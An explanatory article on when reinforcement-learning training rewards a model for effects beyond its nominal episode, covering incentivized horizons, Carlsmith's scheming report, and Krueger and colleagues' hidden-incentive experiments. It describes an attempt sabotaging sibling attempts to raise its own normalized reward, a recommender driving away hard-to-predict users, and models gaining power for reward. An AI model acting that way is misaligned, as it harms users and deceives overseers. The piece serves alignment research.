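# How an action's later consequences reach a model's training after its episode ends: memory, lasting environments, delayed grades and deployment feedback

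## What is a training episode, and where does it end?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, giving it a numerical score, and making the actions that preceded a high score more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, mainly to improve the models at mathematics, programming and work with tools. They usually divide the activity into episodes, such as a game of chess, a conversation or an attempt at a programming task. Each episode starts from a prepared state and ends in a score, and the next one starts afresh. Even so, some training methods can lead a model to favor actions for their effects after the episode ends, depending on how the method links scores to earlier actions.

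### One programming task, graded once

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an openly available language model with 72 billion parameters to fix software bugs. Each task consists of a description of a bug, a copy of the project in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and tests that the faulty code fails. The model issues commands one at a time to search files, edit them or run programs, and reads the output of each before issuing the next. A *submit* command ends the attempt. The tests then run on the edited code, and the attempt earns 1 if the code passes and 0 if it does not, less a penalty if it took too many steps. This training, together with a preliminary round of training on successful attempts, raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set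 of such tasks, from 11 to 39 percent.

The example contains most of the vocabulary of the field. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the model has observed into its next action; here the rule consists of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. An *action* is a command, which the model writes as a string of tokens, or word fragments. The *reward* is the score. The *return* of an action is the sum of the rewards that arrive from that step onwards, often with a discount for delay:

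Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

Policy-gradient methods use returns to change the policy. For each action they compute the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that action more probable, and they move the weights along it by an amount that depends on the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the version for a language model that answers a prompt x with an output y and receives one score R for the whole:

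∇J ≈ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)

The left side is the direction of change that should raise the expected reward. On the right, π is the probability the policy gives each token, and b(x) is a baseline, roughly the expected score on that prompt. The update makes an output more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. The score is outside the sum, so the same number multiplies every token's term.

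Golubev and colleagues have the model make ten attempts at each problem and use the average score as the baseline. They subtract this average from each attempt's score and divide the result by the standard deviation of the ten scores. If three attempts pass, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46. Leaving the length penalty aside, every token of a passing attempt then gets a weight of about +1.5, and every token of a failing attempt gets about −0.65. These weights apply even to wasted commands in the passing attempts and sensible ones in the failing attempts.

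The rule that decides which actions a reward reinforces is called *credit assignment*, and this one is crude. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic* that one wrong command at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct commands after it. Even so, most methods for training language models work this way, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). Zhang counts 56 methods that try to divide the credit more finely. As long as the score comes from the same final test, these methods redistribute credit within the attempt but do not extend it beyond the attempt.

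If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, every rₜ except the last is zero and γ is 1. The return is then the same at every step, and the formula sets no point at which consequences stop counting. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay on the motives that training might produce, describes a single reward at the end as standard practice with language models. A discount would weaken the signal for early actions without cutting it off. In an attempt of 64 commands, which Zhang reports as the average in one set-up, a γ of 0.99 would still leave the first command with 53 percent of the final reward.

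The grader determines which consequences count. If the repair breaks some function that the tests do not cover, the breakage has no effect on R, even if it happens a second after submission. If the developers instead ran the repaired program in a live product for a month and scored it by the number of crashes, the same formula with the same γ would reinforce the first command based on events up to a month later. The *incentivized horizon* is the span after an action within which its consequences can causally change the training update applied to that action. To find it, one has to know what the grader measures and when, because the algorithm's settings alone do not determine it.

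Longer tasks therefore bring longer horizons. Golubev and colleagues first trained on attempts of up to about 65,000 tokens, then on attempts of up to 131,000, with twice as many turns allowed. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that developers might run reinforcement learning on attempts lasting a week or at most a month, but would not run it on attempts lasting a year. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company internally used a model it had trained specifically for long-running tasks.

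### The episode in name and the episode in effect

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later, distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The "intuitive episode", or more plainly the *nominal episode*, is a natural-seeming unit that developers have decided to call an episode and that they reward at its end. The "incentivized episode" is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for failing to optimize. Its length is the incentivized horizon.

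Carlsmith uses an example to put an upper limit on that length. Suppose training runs from 1 January to 1 July 2023. No update can have depended on anything that happened more than six months after an action, because the updates had stopped by then. The true horizon may be far shorter than six months. The limit also falls as training goes on, so for an action taken on 1 June it is one month.

The definition counts only ordinary causal influence, in which the model acts, the consequence occurs, and the later update depends on that consequence. A human supervisor might instead predict the consequence and reward the model immediately, based on that prediction. Carlsmith doesn't count this toward the incentivized episode, but notes that it is one way to train a model for distant results within a short horizon.

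The nominal episode and the incentivized one often coincide, and Carlsmith gives reasons why people take this for granted. The reward comes at the end of the unit, the environment resets before the next, and nothing the model does in one unit has any obvious way of affecting another. The software task fits this description because it starts with a fresh copy of the project and ends with tests. But developers can change any of these features and still call the unit an episode. Carlsmith's cautionary example is the initial training on text, in which a model learns to predict the next token. As Carlsmith understands the transformer, the network design behind these models, this training also favours internal computation at one token that helps predict later ones. It would therefore be wrong to call each prediction an episode and conclude that training never rewards a model for looking further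 ahead. Whether an algorithm will likewise favour giving up reward in one nominal episode for more in the next depends on its details, and researchers have tested this in experiments with small agents.

### Goals that outrun the horizon

None of this determines what a trained model will want. Carlsmith imagines developers who train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. A model that wants coins only within the ten minutes and one that wants coins over all time may behave identically during that period. If they do, they earn the same reward, and because the updates depend only on what happened in those ten minutes, the reward doesn't favor either model.

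Something else has to determine which goal the model learns, and several considerations favour the unlimited goal, which may be simpler. Goals may also have no time limit unless something in training adds one. A model that has learned to solve the problem in front of it does not obviously lose that goal when its five minutes are up. Even a limit learned in training may not be measured in calendar time. If a model has learned to work within a hundred keystrokes, that limit corresponds to no fixed number of hours once the model works for real people, who take their time to reply. Humans are a loose precedent, because some people aim at effects a trillion years away, even though evolution has been running for only a few billion years and cannot have selected anyone for such distant effects.

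Training works against a longer-term goal when pursuing that goal reduces reward within the horizon. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that spends its five minutes writing an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem some time in the next century. The letter might be the better plan for getting the problem solved, but it earns no reward, so the update makes such letters less likely. Without such a conflict, training can leave a longer-term goal unchanged. Separate evidence is needed to show how often models acquire such goals.

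### Actions that share a reward

Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. This definition doesn't mention time, and an episode need not match a transcript, the continuous record of one run of the model. Suppose a model finishes a task and then, in the same transcript, has to report any cheating it did. If the report is scored separately, the work and the report belong to different episodes. If several transcripts contribute to a project that receives one score, they all belong to a single episode.

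This works in cases where elapsed time is a poor guide. The work and the report may fall within the same few minutes, but the score for the report doesn't reinforce the work. Carlsmith's causal test gives the same answer, as long as we apply it to each action separately instead of just asking how much time has passed.

The two definitions differ in other cases. If developers grade a single action after a month, Redwood Research's definition treats it as an episode of one action, regardless of the delay. Redwood Research does care about the size of an episode, measured in actions rather than time, because a model needs enough actions to seize power for the sake of reward. A model that receives its reward after building one training environment has little opportunity to do that, while a model that regards its whole deployment as one episode has much more.

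The definitions also differ on attempts that compete. In the scheme that Golubev and colleagues use, the ten attempts at a problem have separate rewards, so the sharing rule counts them as separate episodes. But the weight on each attempt's tokens depends on the average and standard deviation of all ten scores. Suppose that, in the group where three attempts passed, one of the three had found a way to make the other two fail. The average would fall to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 0.3, and the weight on every token of the sabotaging attempt would double, from about 1.5 to 3. Redwood Research notes that this type of training would select for such sabotage if a model discovered it. Running the attempts in separate sandboxes prevents this. On a shared machine, the effects on other attempts would enter the update, and a causal definition counts those effects while a definition by shared reward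 does not. The causal definition is therefore more useful for deciding how far an action's consequences reach, though the sharing rule is a reminder to ask whose reward it is.

### Is the incentivized episode a confused idea?

Carlsmith introduces the incentivized episode as a unit of time for which we can know "by definition" that training does not directly pressure a model to care about anything later. A commenter on LessWrong, where Carlsmith posted the section, objected that no definition can establish this. The commenter argued that we can know by definition which events do the incentivizing, but we have to find out which goals they incentivize. They suggested the name "incentivizing episode" to make clear that the episode does the incentivizing.

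In the objection's contrived case, developers have superb tools for inspecting a network's internal workings, and they reward whatever patterns amount to caring about the world after some time t. Nothing that happens after t affects the reward, so by Carlsmith's definition this training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about that period, even though the developers are training it to do so. The reader adds that in less artificial cases a correlation is enough. If models that do well within the episode are more likely than others to have some longer-term goal, then selecting for good performance also selects for that goal, just as keeping a number x small also keeps x² small.

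The objection succeeds against the words "by definition". Carlsmith later says the most salient reason to doubt that longer-term goals will arise naturally is that training updates, by definition, do not directly pressure a model to have them. The definition cannot support that argument, and one of Carlsmith's own examples counts against it. In the example, an overseer rewards a model now for decisions that look good for a company's long-run profits, and does it so well that actually pursuing long-run profit earns the most reward. Carlsmith concedes that it is more natural here to speak of direct pressure towards the longer-term goal, and keeps the label "beyond episode" only because the profits themselves come too late to affect any update.

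Despite the objection, coins that turn up in the eleventh minute, after the update, still cannot change that update, whichever goal it favours. The reader proposes to treat the whole of training as the episode, on the grounds that we know only that consequences after training ends exert no pressure. But anyone who knows how a particular system works can usually say much more. For example, once the tests have run on a repaired program and the weights have been updated, nothing that happens to the program later can change the reward for the commands that repaired it.

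The narrower fact matters because it determines which sacrifices training can reward. A model that gives up something early for a larger gain inside the horizon can come out ahead, but if it gives up reward inside the horizon for a gain beyond it, it scores lower and its updates reflect the loss. The reader accepts something close to this by granting that adversarial training, which would deliberately set the two kinds of goal against each other, might overcome the pressure. The incentivized horizon describes which consequences can reach an update, and doesn't by itself imply anything about what the model will come to care about.

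### Four routes past the end

An action's consequences can continue past the end of its nominal episode in four main ways. An agent may keep a memory, so a note it writes in one attempt changes what it reads in a later one. Developers may keep the same environment between attempts, so a later attempt starts with the files, accounts or half-finished repairs that an earlier one left behind. They may assign a grade days after the action, when more of its results are known. And they may use real users' reactions to a released model as data for further training.

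For all four, the question is whether the later consequence enters the update for the earlier action. Suppose a note from Monday's attempt helps Tuesday's attempt pass its tests. But if the plain policy-gradient update applies Tuesday's score only to Tuesday's commands, Monday's decision to write the note gets no credit for that score.

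## When does training reward an action for its effect on a later episode?

A few lines of algebra show exactly what the plain policy-gradient update leaves out when one episode affects the next.

Suppose a policy with parameters θ runs through a long series of episodes, and its own behaviour affects the states in which those episodes start. Write d(s) for the share of episodes that start in state s, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy then does a, and r(s, a) for the reward. In a long episode, a stands for the whole sequence of actions. The average reward per episode is

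J = Σₛ Σₐ d(s) · π(a | s) · r(s, a)

A change in θ changes π. It also changes d, because earlier actions shape later starting states. The product rule therefore gives a gradient with two terms:

∇J = E[R · ∇ log π(A | S)] + E[R · ∇ log d(S)]

Here E is an average over episodes, and S, A and R are the starting state, actions and reward of an episode drawn at random. The term with π, the *own-episode term*, measures how reward changes when the policy's actions change but the starting states stay the same. The term with d, the *starting-state term*, measures how reward changes because the policy brings about different starting states.

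*Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (Comte, Jonckheere and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for continuing systems such as queues. In its set-up, nobody can restart the system between updates, so each round of training begins in the state where the last one stopped. A controller that admits too many jobs in one round leaves a long queue for the next.

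In the usual episodic set-up, developers draw each starting state from a fixed distribution. Then d does not depend on θ, so the starting-state term is zero and the per-episode update misses nothing. When episodes are coupled, the starting-state term is no longer zero, but the per-episode update still computes only the own-episode term. *Derivatives of logarithmic stationary distributions for policy gradient reinforcement learning* (2010) points out that most conventional policy-gradient methods neglect the starting-state term or make no explicit use of it.

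One reason is that the term is hard to estimate. Comte and colleagues explain that d depends in a complicated way on the policy and on dynamics the learner does not know. Their method works where theory supplies the mathematical form of d, which lets them replace the difficult term with a covariance between the reward and a few summary numbers, such as queue lengths. A coding agent's starting states, which include files and notes, have no such convenient form.

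An algorithm can also reach the same total by using the standard policy-gradient theorem, which lets it ignore d and credit each action with all the reward that follows, including reward in later episodes. So an update can account for later episodes either by estimating how the policy changes its starting states or by passing later rewards back to earlier actions. The 2010 method estimates the change in starting states, and it still yields the gradient of long-run reward when the discount factor is 0. A discount factor of 0 therefore does not guarantee short-sighted training, because the result also depends on which terms the algorithm computes.

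### A game against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, designed a game in which both terms are easy to work out. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous choice. In each episode, the agent makes one decision, to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the current episode's reward by 1/2 and raises the next episode's reward by 1. The agent observes nothing, so it cannot tell whether it cooperated in the previous episode.

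| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates in an episode. In the long run, a fraction p of its episodes follow one in which it cooperated, so its average reward per episode is p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

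To get the own-episode term, hold the mix of starting states fixed and raise p. Reward changes at a rate of −1/2, because defecting pays 1/2 more in either row of the table. To get the starting-state term, hold the current actions fixed and raise the share of episodes that start after a cooperation. Reward changes at a rate of +1. The total is +1/2, which matches the slope of (p − 1)/2. An algorithm that followed the whole gradient would learn to cooperate, and one that follows the own-episode term learns to defect. (The actual policy has one parameter, which a smooth function turns into a probability. This scales both terms by the same positive factor.)

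Now let training credit each action with its own reward plus w times the reward of the next episode, where w is the cross-episode discount. The credit for cooperating rather than defecting is

−1/2 + w · 1

so training reinforces cooperation only if w is above 0.5. The threshold is simply the cost divided by the later benefit. Carlsmith describes a similar game in which an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent, and there a weight of just over 0.1 would be enough. Benefits that arrive in small instalments need more. If an action costs 1/2 and adds 0.1 to the reward of every later episode, the condition is 0.1 · (w + w² + w³ + …) > 1/2, which requires w above about 0.83.

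Per-episode policy gradients set w to 0, and some set-ups would make it slightly negative. Golubev and colleagues score each of ten attempts against the average of the ten. If those attempts ran one after another in a shared environment, an action that raised a later attempt's score by 1 would raise the average by 0.1 and so lower the weight on its own attempt by 0.1, before the division by the standard deviation.

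### Does a lucky start reinforce cooperation?

After talking with several researchers, Carlsmith accepted that plain policy gradients learn to defect in such games, but still wasn't sure whether this holds in one case. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether the previous day's agent cooperated, and the update is proportional to how far the reward exceeds what the agent expected. If the previous day's agent did cooperate, the agent gets a good start and more reward than it expected, so the update might reinforce whatever policy tends to produce good starts.

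In Carlsmith's example, cooperating after a good start gives a reward of 10 and defecting gives 11. After a bad start, the rewards are 0 and 1. If good and bad starts are equally common and the agent chooses each action half the time, the expected reward is 5.5. Subtracting this from each reward gives cooperation a weight of +4.5 and defection +5.5 after a good start, and −5.5 and −4.5 after a bad one. Averaged over starts, cooperation gets −0.5 and defection +0.5, so training favors defection. An unexpectedly good start does reinforce cooperation when the agent cooperates after it, but it would have reinforced defection more.

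The conclusion holds even if good and bad starts aren't equally common. For any starting state, the average update favours the action that gets more reward from that state, which here is always defection. Frequent good starts can make the updates noisier, especially if the estimate of expected reward is slow to adjust, but the average update still favours defection. Carlsmith compares this to causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice will cause and ignores any evidence the choice gives about its situation.

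A similar gap between the two gradients appears when developers repeatedly retrain a system on the results of its own deployment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a framework in which the deployed policy changes both the rewards and the way the environment responds to actions. Developers can deploy a policy, collect data, find the best policy for those data, and repeat. This process may settle on a "performatively stable" policy, the best one for the environment that its own deployment creates. A "performatively optimal" policy has the highest reward when its effect on the environment is also taken into account. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work in the field pursued stable policies, which are suboptimal.

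In the game above, permanent defection is stable. It earns −1/2, and when every episode starts after a defection, switching to cooperation would appear to earn −1. Permanent cooperation is optimal, but retraining would move the model away from it, because in the data a cooperator generates, defecting appears to earn 1/2 more. Feeding the consequences of deployment back into training therefore doesn't by itself supply the starting-state term.

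### Hidden incentives and population-based training

Krueger and colleagues asked whether changing only the training method could make a learner exploit its influence on later data. They call this influence "auto-induced distributional shift". They say an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden from a learner that behaves as if the incentive were absent, and revealed to a learner that, with enough capacity and training, would adopt the behaviour more often than chance. They built two small tests in which a learner can improve its later results by accepting a worse result now, and a learner that makes this trade fails the test.

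One test uses supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers. The learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly 0 on the next round. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by σ² on the next round, where σ² is the other number's usual variance. This lowers the total error over time if σ² is larger than the added error.

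In the other test, the cooperation game, the policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, using a discount factor of 0. As the algebra predicts, the plain learners in both tests almost never made the sacrifice.

The researchers then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, PBT ranks the learners and replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. It copies both the weights and settings such as the learning rate, then makes small random changes to the settings. This kind of selection, on top of the ordinary updates inside each run, is called an *outer loop*. In the game, PBT ranked the learners by their reward on the last step of each interval.

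With PBT and a large population, learners often failed both tests, even though the reward was unchanged. In the game, failures became more common as the population grew from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The researchers expected this because a large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy. Shorter intervals also led to more failures, since they give the outer loop more chances to act.

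The two-term gradient explains why selection behaves differently from the updates inside each run. PBT compares learners by the rewards they receive, and those rewards depend on the starting states the learners have created. The comparison therefore includes the effect of d as well as that of π, even though no part of the algorithm calculates either. A steady cooperator earns 0 and a steady defector −1/2, so selection favours cooperation, while REINFORCE pushes towards defection inside each run. The outcome depends on which process is stronger.

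PBT produced cooperation even when T was 1, which meant that selection followed every step and an investment had no time to pay off before selection. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and so tends to start from a better state. In their example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defection and earns 1/2, because its last cooperation gave it a good start, and PBT copies it over one of the others. On the next step, the copy also has a good start and earns 1/2, while the original starts after a defection and earns −1/2.

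The published example stops there with the remark that the cycle repeats. If the same rules continue and no other agent switches, both defectors earn −1/2 on the next step and the three cooperators earn 0, so PBT starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators. Each new copy earns −1 once, because it takes over a start that followed a defection, and 0 after that. Defection can spread only while there are good starts left to use up, so within a few more steps all five agents cooperate again.

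To separate the two explanations, the researchers ran a control for each. In one, they replaced PBT with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to increase the summed reward of the last T steps. This produced cooperation only when T was above 1, as expected if the outer loop's only advantage was a longer time scale. The other control used Q-learning with no outer loop, and its results need separate discussion. The researchers also varied the immediate effect of cooperating from −1/2 to 0 and +1/2, to distinguish a systematic tendency to cooperate from failures of optimization.

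### The news-recommendation simulation

The two tests isolate an incentive in a deliberately artificial setting. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and puts an article in the top position. The choice of top article has two lasting effects. Users of that type become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interests them, and their interest in its topic grows. Training rewards the network only for predicting the current click, but it could make its later predictions easier by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict, or by making the remaining users' interests more uniform.

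The researchers trained 20 networks with PBT, selecting on accuracy every ten steps, and 20 without it, and repeated the comparison 20 times. PBT raised accuracy faster. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster and increased the total change in interests. In a typical run, one type of user came to dominate the audience after a few hundred steps.

More accurate networks might cause more change whatever method trained them, so the researchers also compared networks at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with less change than ordinary training below about 60 percent accuracy, and with more change above it. They infer that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. But the threshold is hard to interpret, because an audience made up of one type of user is easier to predict. High accuracy may therefore be partly a result of the shift in audience rather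 than of skill.

The simulation is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in any real service. The researchers built the shifts in user behaviour into the environment, which they describe as an extremely crude picture of reality. The result also held only when the initial audience was roughly even across user types and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. Within those limits, the simulation extends the finding from the unit tests by showing that selection among learners increased their influence on their own future data, beyond what ordinary training already caused.

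### Why a short-sighted Q-learner sometimes cooperated

Q-learning estimates the value of each action, called its Q-value, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. With a discount factor of 0, an action's Q-value in this experiment was the average immediate reward the agent had received after taking it. The agent took the action with the higher Q-value on 90 percent of steps and chose at random between the two on the rest, so it took the lower-valued action on 5 percent of steps. The calculation involved no outer loop and no future reward. Yet in three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in their main text, the agent cooperated on 80 to 90 percent of steps.

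Their explanation is again a correlation between the current action and the previous one. If each action were equally likely to follow a cooperation or a defection, the Q-values would be the column averages of the payoff table, 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating. But if each action mostly follows itself, cooperation mostly earns 0 and defection mostly earns −1/2. These shifts can make the two estimates roughly equal. Carlsmith's reading is similar. A cooperating agent finds itself in good episodes more often, so those episodes count for more in the Q-value of cooperation.

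This account is incomplete, because a fixed policy produces no such correlation. Suppose the agent always prefers cooperation and defects at random on 5 percent of steps. Then 95 percent of its episodes start after a cooperation, and this holds equally for the episodes in which it happens to defect. The Q-values would settle at

Q(defect) = 0.95 · 1/2 + 0.05 · (−1/2) = 0.45

Q(cooperate) = 0.95 · 0 + 0.05 · (−1) = −0.05

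Defection's estimated value would be higher by 1/2, which is the immediate reward lost by cooperating. The agent would have come to prefer defection long before the estimates reached these values, so this learner cannot settle into steady cooperation.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, proved a general result of this kind for settings where the agent's policy itself affects the situation it faces. A learner that relies on estimated values can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, meaning one that chooses only actions that are optimal given the policy itself. In the game, permanent defection is ratifiable but permanent cooperation is not. Bell and colleagues also found cases in which a learner normally fails to converge to any policy.

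In the cooperating runs, the agent's preference must instead keep switching. While the agent prefers cooperation, it updates Q(defect) on only 5 percent of steps, mostly with rewards of +1/2, so the estimate rises slowly. When Q(defect) overtakes Q(cooperate), the agent begins to defect regularly. The first defection usually earns +1/2, but those that follow it earn −1/2, and the agent now updates Q(defect) on 95 percent of steps. Q(defect) soon falls below Q(cooperate), which has hardly changed because the agent has rarely cooperated in the meantime. The agent then returns to cooperation with a low estimate of defection, formed largely from defections that followed other defections. It therefore cooperates for long spells, with short spells of defection between them.

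The published figures fit this explanation closely. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* reports in its appendix that both Q-values are about −0.07 in the cooperating runs. Cooperating earns 0 after a cooperation and −1 after a defection, so an average of −0.07 means that about 93 percent of cooperations followed a cooperation. Defecting earns 1/2 after a cooperation and −1/2 after a defection, so the same average means that only about 43 percent of defections followed a cooperation. Under a fixed policy, these two shares would have been equal. Both shares can hold only if the agent cooperates about 86 percent of the time, which is within the observed range.

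The appendix reports Q-values of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating in the runs that ended in defection. The calculation that rules out steady cooperation gives nearly the same values, −0.45 and −0.95, for a fixed policy of defection with 5 percent random cooperation.

The appendix also shows that the effect is fragile. The agent always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it an artificial memory of defecting after a defection and receiving a reward of −1/2, and made the first episode start as if it had just cooperated. With this preparation, 10 of 30 runs led to mostly cooperative behaviour, compared with 3 of 5 in the main text. The behaviour persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they had no proof that it would last indefinitely.

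*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) found the same uneven updating in two separate Q-learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player can keep two dollars or invest them in a pool that grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 and is then split equally. A player always earns more by keeping the money. But when g was large, the learners cooperated most of the time, in irregular cycles, even though they had no memory of past play and so couldn't punish each other for defecting. During cooperation, occasional experiments make defection look profitable. Once both players defect, the estimated value of defection drops quickly, while the estimate for cooperation stays high because they seldom try it.

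Banchio and Mantegazza approximated this process in continuous time and found that, for players who start with identical estimates, cooperation can persist only if the rate of random experiments is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g). At g = 1.8 this is about 67 percent, far above the 10 percent used in their simulations. They also showed that learners avoid the cycles if they update the estimates for all actions at the same speed. In their model, the cycles result from how the algorithm estimates values and can occur even if the learner places no value on future reward.

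Starting estimates can also matter in other forms of Q-learning. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that learners trained in self-play can learn a cooperative rule if their initial Q-values are optimistic enough. Under this rule, a player repeats its last choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. This mechanism differs from the one in the game against a past self because the rule depends on the result of the previous round. Both cases show that a reward table and a discount factor alone do not determine what a value-based learner will do.

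The anomaly does not carry over directly to the policy-gradient methods commonly used to train language models, because those methods do not choose actions by comparing two averages built up over different periods. If an update uses current data and credits an action only with its own episode's reward, the update's average direction depends on what each action earns from the same starting state.

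### Selection by survival

In the comments on Wei Dai's (2019) post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a commenter named Ofer gave an even simpler example of an algorithm that looks only at the current episode and still favours behaviour that helps later ones. The algorithm leaves a model unchanged if the model achieves the episode's goal, and completely randomizes its weights if it fails. After a long enough time, we should expect to find a model that succeeds in every subsequent episode, if such a model exists, because any other model would eventually fail and have its weights randomized.

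In the game, suppose a reward of 0 or more counts as a success. A steady defector that starts after a cooperation earns 1/2 and survives, but it then earns −1/2 and the algorithm erases it. A steady cooperator that starts after a cooperation earns 0 every time and survives indefinitely. The algorithm never adds up rewards across episodes. It favours cooperation because a model's action in one episode sets the state in which it starts the next.

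Wei Dai replied that gradient descent seems different, since the gradient for a single episode should lead away from any parameters that worsen that episode to improve later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that Ofer's algorithm should not count as episodic, because it optimizes total performance and in effect ignores the boundaries between episodes. Dai asked how anyone could recognize an episodic algorithm without running it. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm is more likely to produce a policy if that policy brings high rewards in future episodes. For most algorithms in use at the time, he thought it fairly clear that the optimizer did not work across episode boundaries.

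In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, agreed that ordinary reinforcement learning applies a discount factor between the steps within an episode but not between episodes. But he expected that a model trained where episodes do affect one another might naturally apply something like its learned discount beyond the artificial boundary between them. His claim is about how a model generalizes and Christiano's is about what the algorithm optimizes, so both could be right. Dai's point applies, though, where the model's concern for later episodes reduces its reward in the current one.

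### How strong are outer loops in practice?

Any procedure that chooses among trained models can act as an outer loop. A developer may train several models and keep one, go back to an earlier checkpoint, or adopt the training method that gave the best results. In Carlsmith's example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft while ordinary training updates them, and the developers then keep the agent that does best in the final game. If an agent could do better in that game by sacrificing earlier ones, the developers' selection would create at least some pressure to do so.

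The essay *Non-myopia stories* describes a more frequent form of selection. In its example, 100 agents collect stamps, and each receives a reward at the end of the day for that day's stamps. Gradient descent updates the agents every ten days, and every 50 days the developers copy the weights of the best 50 over those of the worst 50. The daily reward gives an agent no reason to prepare for the next day, but the selection favours agents that do. The essay also describes engineers' tuning of training settings as a weak outer loop, and leaves open whether it is strong enough to have this effect.

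Carlsmith considers such pressures generally much weaker than gradient descent. Researchers also add some selection when they informally try many algorithms and keep what works, but Carlsmith thinks this is weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model. A rough calculation supports this view. Choosing the best of 1,000 models supplies at most about 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all of a model's weights, and in the case considered here it pushes against the behaviour that selection would favour.

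The results with PBT show that the weaker process can still outweigh the stronger one under some conditions. Krueger and colleagues attribute PBT's unusual control to two features: it copies weights as well as settings, so it can preserve a cooperative policy directly, and it does this many times within a single training run. The game also helps, because its policy has only one parameter, with a random starting value. A large population therefore contains fairly cooperative agents from the beginning, and selection only has to keep them. A complex plan that sacrifices reward today for reward next week would first have to arise in some model, and then survive the gradient updates between selections.

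A single choice among finished runs lacks the repetition that population-based training relies on. Choosing a training method is even less direct, because it passes on settings rather than weights. Carlsmith's argument is therefore persuasive for occasional choices among a few large models, but less so for automated selection that copies weights at short intervals. For intermediate cases, the answer depends on how much the candidates differ in the relevant behaviour and how quickly ordinary training removes those differences.

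Whether selection favours effects on later episodes also depends on the score developers use to compare models, even if the gradient updates and number of candidates stay the same. PBT could favour cooperation because it scored each learner in an environment that the learner's earlier actions had shaped. If developers compare checkpoints on fresh copies of the same tasks, the starting states don't depend on what each model did before, so improving conditions for later episodes gives a model no advantage. If they compare checkpoints by the results of a long-running service, a model that improved its own later conditions would score higher.

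## What does training reward when an agent keeps a memory between episodes?

A memory store is text or data that an agent writes in one episode and can read in a later one. A coding agent might keep a file of lessons about a project, and a shopping assistant might keep a note of a customer's shoe size. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 218 papers on such memory from 2023 to 2025 and describes a shift from fixed rules for managing it towards models trained to manage it.

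Whether training rewards an agent for writing a note depends on how developers use the memory. They may add it only after training, when the weights no longer change. They may include it in training but credit each episode's actions only with that episode's reward. Or they may credit writing a note with the reward from later episodes in which the agent reads it. The agent might behave much the same in all three cases, but only the third reinforces writing notes for their benefit to later episodes.

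### A store added after training

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested how much an agent can gain from a memory store while its weights stay fixed. They used 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In each task, the agent talks to a customer played by another language model and has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Nearly all the tasks are graded on whether the bank's database ends in the correct state.

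Each task had four trials, and the researchers ran every task once before repeating any. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote a lesson as a rule about what to do in a given situation. In one condition, the feedback was only whether the agent had succeeded. In another, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. A control agent could search the policy documents but kept nothing between trials.

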